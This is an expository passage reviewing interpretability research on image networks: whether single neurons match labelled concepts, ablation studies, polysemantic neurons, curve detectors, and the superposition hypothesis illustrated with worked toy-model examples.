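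These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that neurons are no better than random directions, at least for the conv5 layers of these networks. Some random directions still match concepts. After the 80% fall, a fifth of the original number of unique detectors remain, and each is a mixture of neurons. This fits the impression reported in *Feature Visualization*.

### Why a random rotation is a weak rival

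Bau and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a partly "disentangled" representation, meaning one that separates the factors behind an image into different neurons. The rotation test supports only partial disentanglement, because it would give a similar result if concepts were spread over small groups of neurons.

Suppose a layer of 256 neurons represents dogs along a direction that gives equal weight to four neurons. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 0.5. A unit of activity along the dog direction raises each of the four neurons by 0.5 but changes a typical random axis by only about 0.06. The four neurons would match dogs much better than random axes would, although none of them is the dog feature. Rotating the layer would destroy these matches, so the number of detectors would fall.

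The gradual rotations don't solve this problem. The count falls along a path towards a random set of axes, but a better set could lie along another path. In 256 dimensions there are 32,640 independent ways to start turning the axes, so a random path is very unlikely to lead to the best set. The experiment therefore shows that neurons score higher than typical directions, but not whether they score higher than the best ones. Bau and colleagues expected that concepts would often line up with combinations of several neurons, as earlier studies had found.

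The labels also limit the conclusion. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it responds to something missing from Broden, however consistently it does so. The same is true of rotated axes, so this doesn't obviously bias the comparison. But the test only counts matches to things people had chosen to label, so neither a neuron nor a rotated axis would get credit for matching a visual pattern that has no common name.

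Keeping only each neuron's best label also hides its responses to other things. A neuron with an IoU of 0.06 for dogs and 0.05 for horses is counted only as a dog detector. The project page lists GoogLeNet neuron 759 as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, but Bau and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. These may share one feature, a smooth white shape, for which Broden has no label. Other neurons may respond to unrelated things, and a count of unique detectors can't distinguish the two cases.

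According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), later methods can also describe neurons with logical combinations of labels or weighted sums of concepts. A neuron's description might be "blue and not water", for example. These methods can describe a mixed neuron more accurately, but this doesn't show that the neuron is a better unit of analysis than some other direction.

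### Fitting combinations to a concept

In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues compared individual neurons only with combinations produced by random rotations. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made a stronger comparison by testing combinations of neurons chosen for the concept in question.

They argued that a layer almost has to use combinations, because it usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts to represent. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has 256 neurons, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of neurons in conv5 to 768 in a modified AlexNet, more unique detectors appeared, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few more. So a shortage of neurons might explain some of the mixing, but adding neurons doesn't keep producing detectors for new concepts.

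Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of the 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, they chose the neuron with the highest IoU on one part of the dataset and measured its IoU on another part. They then fitted a weight wₖ for every neuron in the layer, using the first part, and highlighted the pixels where

Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] > 0

The square brackets equal 1 where the neuron exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere.

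They also ran a classification test on 1,189 concepts. The task was to tell whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image, using each neuron's average activation over the image. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the fitted combination did at least as well as the single neuron.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
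| Detecting its presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The combinations did better than the best single neuron for most concepts in every layer, and up to four times as well for some colours. Fong and Vedaldi reported improvements of five to six times in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as tracking objects in videos. The improvements were two to four times in networks trained on labelled images.

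The highlighting test probably exaggerates the advantage of combinations. A single neuron can highlight only about 0.5% of positions, whereas a combination can highlight every position where any of several neurons exceeds its threshold. In the dog example above, the best possible neuron scores 0.25, but four such neurons highlighting different parts of the dogs could together score 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from highlighting a larger area. This would help explain why colours, which cover large areas, gained so much and did best with 128 neurons.

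The classification test doesn't have this problem, because the single neuron also gets its own fitted weight and cut-off. A smaller weakness is that Fong and Vedaldi chose the neuron with the largest weight in the full combination, which isn't always the neuron that does best alone. Still, the result of 88.1% in conv5 is good evidence that one neuron rarely holds everything the layer represents about a concept.

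When the combinations did worse than the single neuron, the main cause seems to have been a shortage of training examples. This happened for 133 concepts in conv5 in the classification test, and 103 of these had 20 or fewer positive examples. In the highlighting test, the combinations also did badly on objects that covered less than 1% of an image.

Most concepts could be detected with only part of the layer. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of conv5 neurons, highlighting worked best with about eight neurons for parts and materials and 16 for objects. Performance on the classification test levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Neurons that did well alone also tended to get larger weights in the combination, a correlation that was statistically significant for 82% of concepts in conv5. A concept thus seems to be concentrated in a modest number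 of neurons, so a single neuron would match it better than a random direction but less well than a combination of neurons.

Fong and Vedaldi also looked at individual images, because the IoU for a whole dataset can hide complete failures. For dogs and trains, the best neuron scored zero on many images that contained the concept, often because it never reached its threshold anywhere in the picture. They then chose images from across the range of nonzero scores. The combinations of neurons for dogs and airplanes highlighted sensible regions in most of these images, but the single neurons did so only near the top of the range.

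Network Dissection also found that concepts shared neurons. In every layer, a few neurons were the best match for many concepts, and in almost every layer, a substantial share of neurons were the best match for none. A neuron shared by several concepts may still respond to just one thing. Conv5 neuron 66 highlighted sheep, horses and cows, which Broden lists as separate concepts, but in each case the region was the animal's torso.

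Fitting a combination of neurons to each concept requires labels, and with enough adjustable weights, the fit could pick up information that the layer doesn't represent in any simple way. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched without labels for a rotation of the neuron axes that would leave only a few axes strongly active at each image position. They then used the Broden labels to name and score the new axes.

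Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the learned rotation with the neurons on two measures. The first adds up the IoU scores of all the axes, and the second counts only the best axis for each concept. The learned rotation scored higher than the neurons in an 18-layer ResNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In VGG-16 it scored higher on the first measure and roughly tied on the second. So several networks had a rotation that scored better than the neurons, but choosing rotations at random would almost never find one.

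As in Net2Vec, the size of this advantage is uncertain because the learned axes had fitted thresholds, while the neurons kept the threshold of 0.5%. The learned axes could therefore highlight areas closer in size to the labelled ones. The result also depended on a term in the search that kept every axis in use. Without it, the learned axes scored worse than the neurons on the first measure.

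## 2018 to 2020: what happens when single neurons are removed

Network Dissection and Net2Vec measure how well a neuron's response matches something people have labelled, but not whether the network uses the neuron. In a network trained to recognise scenes, a neuron could respond to every lamp and still contribute nothing to recognising bedrooms. The later layers might give its activation almost no weight, or get the same information from other lamp neurons. The lamp might also make no difference because the bed is enough to identify the room.

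Ablation tests whether the network depends on a neuron. A researcher fixes the neuron's activation at zero or at its average, then runs the later layers as usual, without retraining. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on the neuron for some of its correct answers. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about what these tests showed, largely because they measured accuracy in different ways.

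### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They tested a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they removed a whole channel at a time. They removed neurons and channels by setting their activations to zero, after finding that setting them to the average did more damage.

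To measure how strongly a neuron favours one class, they computed its average activation for each class and then a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation across all other classes. For a channel, they first averaged over the positions in its map. A neuron with an average of 8 for cats and 2 for the other classes has an index of (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. The index is 0 if all classes activate the neuron equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

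The index poorly predicted how much removing a neuron would hurt the network's performance. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels also did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or the images that activate them most, may be misleading.

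They also found that networks relied more on single neurons when they had memorised their training images. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. But the networks trained on shuffled labels were also more sensitive to random noise added to all neurons at once, so their fragility was not specific to the neuron axes.

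The index in this study measures selectivity for classes rather than for things in the picture, which is the study's main weakness as evidence in the dispute about image regions. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 100 kinds of scene, and one neuron responds only to lamps. Its average activation is 5 in each of 40 indoor classes and 0 in the other 60. Then μ_rest is 39 × 5 / 99 = 1.97, and the index is only 0.43, even though the neuron responds to just one thing. Conversely, a neuron that responds to both snow and ski lifts could have an index near 1 if both appear mainly in ski resorts. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

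### Damage to particular classes

The other weakness is the use of overall performance, which can hide large losses in individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations on AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, but measured accuracy for each class separately. One neuron in AlexNet's conv5 responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

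A small example shows how the average can hide this. Suppose a network has 100 classes with the same number of test images in each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing one of two neurons.

| Classes | Without neuron A | Without neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | −40 | −1 |
| Youth hostel | −20 | −1 |
| Ten other classes | +4 each | −1 each |
| Remaining 88 classes | 0 | −1 each |
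| Average of all 100 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

By overall accuracy, neuron B is five times as important as neuron A, but the network relies heavily on neuron A to recognise bedrooms. The gains in the ten other classes are realistic, since a network that predicts "bedroom" less often will also mislabel fewer other images as bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues found similar small gains in a few classes, with no obvious connection to what the neuron responded to.

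The example also suggests why selective neurons can seem unimportant. Removing a neuron that serves only a few classes can't change average accuracy much, while removing one that contributes a little to every class can. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective neuron tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class.

When removed individually, more than half of the neurons in conv5 lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure needs a baseline because the worst-hit of 365 classes will usually lose some accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues provided one by rotating the layer's axes at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotating back. The worst-hit class generally lost more accuracy when they removed a neuron than when they removed a random direction. As in Network Dissection,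 this compares neurons with typical directions, not the best ones.

They also tested whether a neuron's highlighted regions could predict which class would be harmed most by removing that neuron. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights and scored every conv5 neuron against the labelled concepts in Broden. They then fitted a classifier on three of the copies to predict the most harmed class from a neuron's scores. On the other two copies, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. This links the regions to the network's behaviour much more directly than their match with labels does, although the classifier was wrong for most neurons.

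Removing several neurons had a much larger effect than removing one. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the conv5 neuron whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Accuracy fell by an average of about 28 points after five neurons and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

### Removing objects from a generated picture

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran similar tests on VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. They measured how accurately the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

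| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so they did not pick neurons that happened to matter for the test images.

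The important neurons were rarely exclusive to one class. Losing a single class out of 365 can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, but removing the 20 ski resort neurons lowered it by 0.7, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. Each of the 365 classes has 20 important neurons, and there are only 512 neurons in total, so the average neuron is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. A neuron could be important to many classes because it detects something they share, such as snow, or because it responds to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues found that neurons important to more classes tended to match labelled concepts better, which favours the first explanation.

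An image generator allows a more direct test, because the effect of an ablation is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to turn random numbers into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. The first network's activations come before the picture, so a neuron whose map matches the trees may be helping to draw them, but it isn't detecting them.

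They took a generator trained on pictures of churches and found the 20 neurons in one layer whose maps best matched the trees in its output. Setting these neurons to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The researchers chose these neurons only by the regions they highlighted and then tested their effect, whereas in the ski resort experiment they had chosen neurons by the damage their removal caused.

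Bau and colleagues could also add an object at a chosen place. When they raised 20 door neurons to a high value at one position in the map, the generator often produced a door at the corresponding place in the picture, with a size and style that suited the building. This ties a group of neurons to an image region more firmly than any matching score does, because the researchers chose where to activate the neurons. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but hardly ever in trees or the sky, so the neurons' effect depended on the rest of the layer.

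Some objects were also hard to remove. In *GAN Dissection*, an earlier paper on the same method, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched for the 20 neurons with the largest effect on each object in generated pictures of conference rooms. Removing them erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They suggested that chairs are an essential part of a conference room for the generator. They also noted that objects tended to depend on more than one neuron. The 2020 study includes generated kitchens with large windows in which the main window neuron was not active. The evidence from generators is therefore mostly about groups of neurons, and a group of 20 could share a feature that none of them represents alone.

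### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network loses, but the network may only depend on a selective neuron because it learned to work with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective neurons in the first place. During training, they added the class selectivity index to the quantity that the network minimises:

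loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α pushes selectivity down, and a positive α pushes it up. The selectivity index was averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, excluding the output layer, which has to be selective.

Moderate reductions in selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 at α = −1, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In the 18-layer ResNet, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

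A network could satisfy this training rule by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. The neurons would then look unselective, but some direction in the layer would still respond to one class as strongly as before. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for its most selective directions. In most layers, these also became less selective as the pressure increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved to combinations of neurons. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed, so the training may have made the neurons there less selective without removing the selective directions.

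These results show that good classifiers don't need neurons devoted to single classes, at least before the output layer. They are weaker evidence about neurons that respond to particular things in an image. A network full of lamp, wheel and fur detectors could have low class selectivity, because each of these things appears in images from many classes.

Selectivity may still be useful in some networks. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied a 50-layer ResNet trained on the full ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply at the start of training, then fell back within a few passes through the data. Suppressing it from the beginning made the final network significantly worse, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Throughout training, removing selective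 neurons did more damage than removing random ones in the final block of layers, but less in earlier blocks. The answer to Morcos and colleagues' question therefore depends on the layer as well as on the measure of damage.

### Why damage and meaning can come apart

Removing a neuron can have no effect even if the network uses what that neuron represents. Suppose two neurons both respond to lamps, and either is enough to raise accuracy on bedrooms by 20 points. Only removing both would lower accuracy, so a researcher who removed each one separately would conclude that the network doesn't use lamps to recognize bedrooms.

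One remedy is to measure a neuron's contribution in many partly ablated versions of the network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared reward. The method removes every neuron, restores them one by one in random order, and averages the improvement each neuron brings over many such orders. In the lamp example, whichever neuron comes first brings 20 points and the other brings none, so each gets a value of 10. Computing this exactly is impossible for a large network, so they estimated it by sampling. They scored 17,216 channels in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the ten channels with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random channels had no effect.

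The opposite problem occurs when neurons carry information only in combination. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two neurons that each carry no information about the class but together determine it. Suppose each neuron is on half the time, and a picture belongs to the first class when exactly one of them is on. Each neuron is on equally often in both classes, so its selectivity index is 0, even though the network could only guess the class without it.

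*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) studies a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images and does worse when the images contain speckle, a grainy kind of noise. The study ran the model on a noisy image and reset chosen neurons to their values for the clean version, rather than removing them. Resetting the 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Resetting 64 others recovered 44.1% of the lost quality, and 96.5% of this gain remained when the 36 were held at their noisy values. This shows that a strong and specific response is not enough to identify the neurons that matter for a task, though the result is less surprising than it would be for object detectors, since a neuron that tracks noise need not carry much information about the scene.

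Even severe damage from removing a neuron doesn't show what the neuron represents. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled the transistors in a simulated chip from an early games console, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so one might call them "Donkey Kong transistors", but they perform simple operations such as helping to add numbers. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". Likewise, a neuron whose removal hurts only the recognition of bedrooms might compute something that has little to do with beds but happens to matter for bedrooms among the classes tested.

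Testing more classes helps, but researchers still have to interpret the pattern of damage. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) removed all the face-selective neurons from a version of AlexNet trained without labels. The ten most affected ImageNet categories lost 53.2 points on average, but were almost unaffected when scene-selective neurons were removed instead. This is strong evidence that the two groups have different functions. However, the most affected categories included several breeds of dog, so "face" may be too narrow a description, or some of the neurons may respond to dogs for another reason.

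A neuron that responds to several things can also look specialised if the test covers only one of them. In the rotated two-neuron layer from the first section, the second neuron responds to both fur and wheels. The output is 3 for fur and 1 for a wheel, and removing the second neuron lowers these to 1.44 and −1.08. Someone who tested only pictures of wheels would see the output fall below zero and might call the second neuron a wheel neuron, although it also supplies more than half of the output for fur. Removing the fur direction, (0.8, 0.6), instead lowers the output for fur to 0 and leaves the output for a wheel at 1.

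## 2016 to 2022: neurons that respond to unrelated things, and superposition as an explanation

Some of the earliest pictures of what neurons respond to showed mixtures. For example, Girshick and colleagues showed a neuron that responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots. In 2016, researchers began to study such neurons as a topic in their own right. They had to work out whether each neuron responds to one thing that varies in appearance or to several unrelated things, and why training would produce neurons that do the latter.

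### Several kinds of image for one neuron

A neuron can respond to very different pictures that all show one concept. In an image classifier, the output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of vegetables and a shop front. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) developed a way to show each kind of picture separately. For a hidden neuron, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most and grouped them into ten clusters, using the activations of the whole layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from this blurry average instead of from random pixels.

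In a close copy of AlexNet, the pictures for each neuron in the first two layers showed no clear variety. From conv3 onwards, the pictures for a single neuron differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers also in the number and type of objects. The strangest mixtures appeared in the fully connected layers. The images that activated neuron 22 in fc6, the first of these layers, included turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The search for an image that would activate this neuron ended at something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of faces or cars.

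Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether this neuron responded to several unrelated things or to one shape they had in common. Maps of the pixels that contributed to its activation marked the outlines of divers, bells, heads and wheels, and most of these images contain a rounded outline a bit like goggles. The example is also of little use for questions about image regions, because neurons in fc6 have no activation maps.

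A clearer case is neuron 55 in mixed4e, a convolutional layer of GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). *Feature Visualization* presents several optimised images for this neuron, which show cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that these have no subtle property in common, because the optimised images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Black and colleagues show a neuron in a later layer of the same architecture that responds to dog noses and metal poles.

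The activation map of neuron 55 highlights a cat's face in one picture and the front of a car in another, so only comparing pictures shows that the neuron responds to both. Such neurons also make a network's weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 different relationships.

### Curve detectors

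The same researchers wanted at least one case that would convince people who doubted that any neuron had a clear meaning. They chose ten neurons in mixed3b, an earlier layer of GoogLeNet, that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at a different orientation. Curves are easy to draw, so researchers can test these neurons on synthetic images as well as photographs.

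*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) contains the most detailed work on neuron 379. Nick Cammarata took equal numbers of images from each level of activation, more than 800 in total, and sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves at the expected orientation, and those that activated it moderately tended to be flatter or tilted curves.

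The weak activations are less clear. Neuron 379 was active in 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of those images. To find out how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. When the researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the rest, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. They attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise. That is plausible, but the 55% comes from one person's labels, and the explanation of the other 45% is less certain.

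The drawn images gave cleaner results. Some simple curves activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Changing a curve's colour or brightness made little difference, while straight lines and sharp corners did not activate the neurons strongly. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

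The best evidence that these neurons detect curves comes from their weights. The curve detectors in mixed3b receive input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The strong positive weights from a simpler detector of the same orientation lie along the shape of a curve, and detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve neurons with hand-set weights that follow the same principle. Their responses approximate those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues concede that this evidence doesn't rule out a rare second use for these neurons. But it does show that a single neuron's label can predict its response to new images and explain how the network computes that response. Researchers picked curve detectors because they seemed clean, so these results don't show how common clean neurons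 are.

### How many neurons are mixed

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) estimated how common mixtures are among the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes. It extended Network Dissection so that a label could be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search started with single concepts, combined them with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step.

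The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. This rise is unsurprising, because longer formulas give the search more ways to fit the same mask. The formulas were more useful for correcting labels. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and added volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

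Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by eye, together with their formulas.

| What the neuron responded to | Neurons | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names, such as kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| One visual pattern across concepts with unrelated names | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | 31% |

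The second row shows how much the result depends on the available labels. One neuron had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which reads like a list of unrelated objects. The pictures showed that it responded to vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for. Someone who judged only by the words would have called 53% of the sample mixed instead of 31%.

The 31% could also be wrong in either direction. Some of the 40 neurons may respond to a shared pattern that the researchers missed. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search can miss the best formula, so a more coherent description may exist for some neurons. But the masks covered only each neuron's strongest activations, as in Network Dissection, so weaker responses to other things didn't count. Mu and Andreas didn't repeat the analysis on rotated axes, so the figure can't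 show whether neurons are more or less mixed than other directions.

Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, which trains an image network and a language network to match pictures with text. They found neurons that respond to photographs of a particular person, drawings of that person and the person's written name. The highlighted region might be a face in one image and a line of print in another. It makes sense to call such a neuron monosemantic, since everything that activates it refers to one person, but its regions share no visual pattern. Because CLIP mixes words and pictures, a written label stuck on an object can also make the model misclassify the object as whatever the label names.

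### A car detector spread over dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why mixed neurons form by following a car detector from one layer of GoogLeNet to the next. The detector is a neuron in mixed4c, and its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its filter and wheels in the lower part. The weights into the next layer spread its output over a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and that layer has no such car detector.

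In this circuit, the network separates cars from dogs in mixed4c and then mixes them again, so its neurons that respond to both are not explained by a failure to separate the two. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, so dog neurons are valuable and the network has many of them. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can distinguish them by the pattern of activity across the dog neurons.

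They called this arrangement superposition, which is their interpretation of the weights in one circuit. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis that explains it by proposing that the layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m.

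### A small network with known features

In a real image network, nobody has a list of the true features to count. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data in which they chose the features themselves. The network compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m neurons and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h holds the activations of the m neurons, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where the importance Iᵢ weights the errors on feature i.

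Writing out the output for a single feature shows how the others affect it:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i

The sum is the interference. It is zero if the other features' directions are all at right angles to Wᵢ. When n is greater than m and the network represents all n features, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The network can represent one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both by giving them weights of 1 and −1, which makes the neuron's value x₁ − x₂. If only the second feature is active, at 0.8, the neuron's value is −0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(−0.8) = 0 and ReLU(0.8) = 0.8, which match the inputs. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, the neuron's value is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.5.

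Sharing the neuron therefore costs something only when both features are active. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and give the first feature an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I. The average losses are:

- Storing both features: (1 + I)p²/6
- Storing only the first, and always outputting the average value for the second: I(p/3 − p²/4)

If the features are equally important, storing both gives lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only when p is below 16%, because errors on the important feature outweigh the benefit of representing the other. In the experiments, trained networks also switched sharply between not representing a feature, storing it in a shared dimension, and storing it in its own dimension, depending on sparsity and importance.

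The final ReLU is essential, because without it the output for the first feature in the example above would be −0.8 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear version of the network never benefits from storing more features than it has neurons.

### Interference among five features

When a model with two neurons was trained on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, it arranged the five feature directions as a regular pentagon. Suppose the features, going round the pentagon, are fur, wheel, text, grass and lamp. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an inner product of −0.81. The table gives the values just before the final ReLU, assuming all directions have length 1 and b is zero.

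| Active features (each at 1) | Fur | Wheel | Text | Grass | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Fur and wheel | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Fur and text | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only fur is active, ReLU removes the negative values but leaves 0.31 for wheel and lamp. The network can remove these too by making b negative and lengthening the directions to compensate. With a squared length of 1.447 and b = −0.447, the output is 1 for fur and 0 for the other four features, but weakly active features then come out too low or as 0.

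Errors are worse when two features are active at once. In the last row, fur and text almost cancel out, and the largest output is for a wheel that isn't there. Sparse features are rarely active together. When each feature is active 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, compared with 84% when each is active half the time.

Both neurons in this network respond to several features. Rotating the axes would not give each feature its own neuron, because there are only two axes for five feature directions. The axes also have no special status, because the hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating the whole pentagon leaves the output unchanged.

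### Some features with their own neuron, others sharing

To get a hidden layer more like those in image networks, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to it too:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes now differ from other directions. The researchers used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

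| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Clean and mixed neurons can form in the same layer, and the most important features each have their own neuron. In the last row, each feature corresponds to one of the ten possible pairs of the five neurons.

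The two shared neurons in the second row work much like the dog neurons in GoogLeNet. Suppose their three features are poodles, huskies and cars, with weights of (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). After ReLU, a poodle activates only the first neuron, a husky only the second, and a car both. If b is −1 for the car output and 0 for the other two, a poodle produces a car output of 1 − 1 = 0. A car produces a car output of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and a poodle output of 1 − 1 = 0. The network can distinguish all three, but the first neuron's activation map would highlight both poodles and cars, and neither neuron's map would highlight cars alone. A poodle and a husky in the same place would cancel out, and the network would detect neither.

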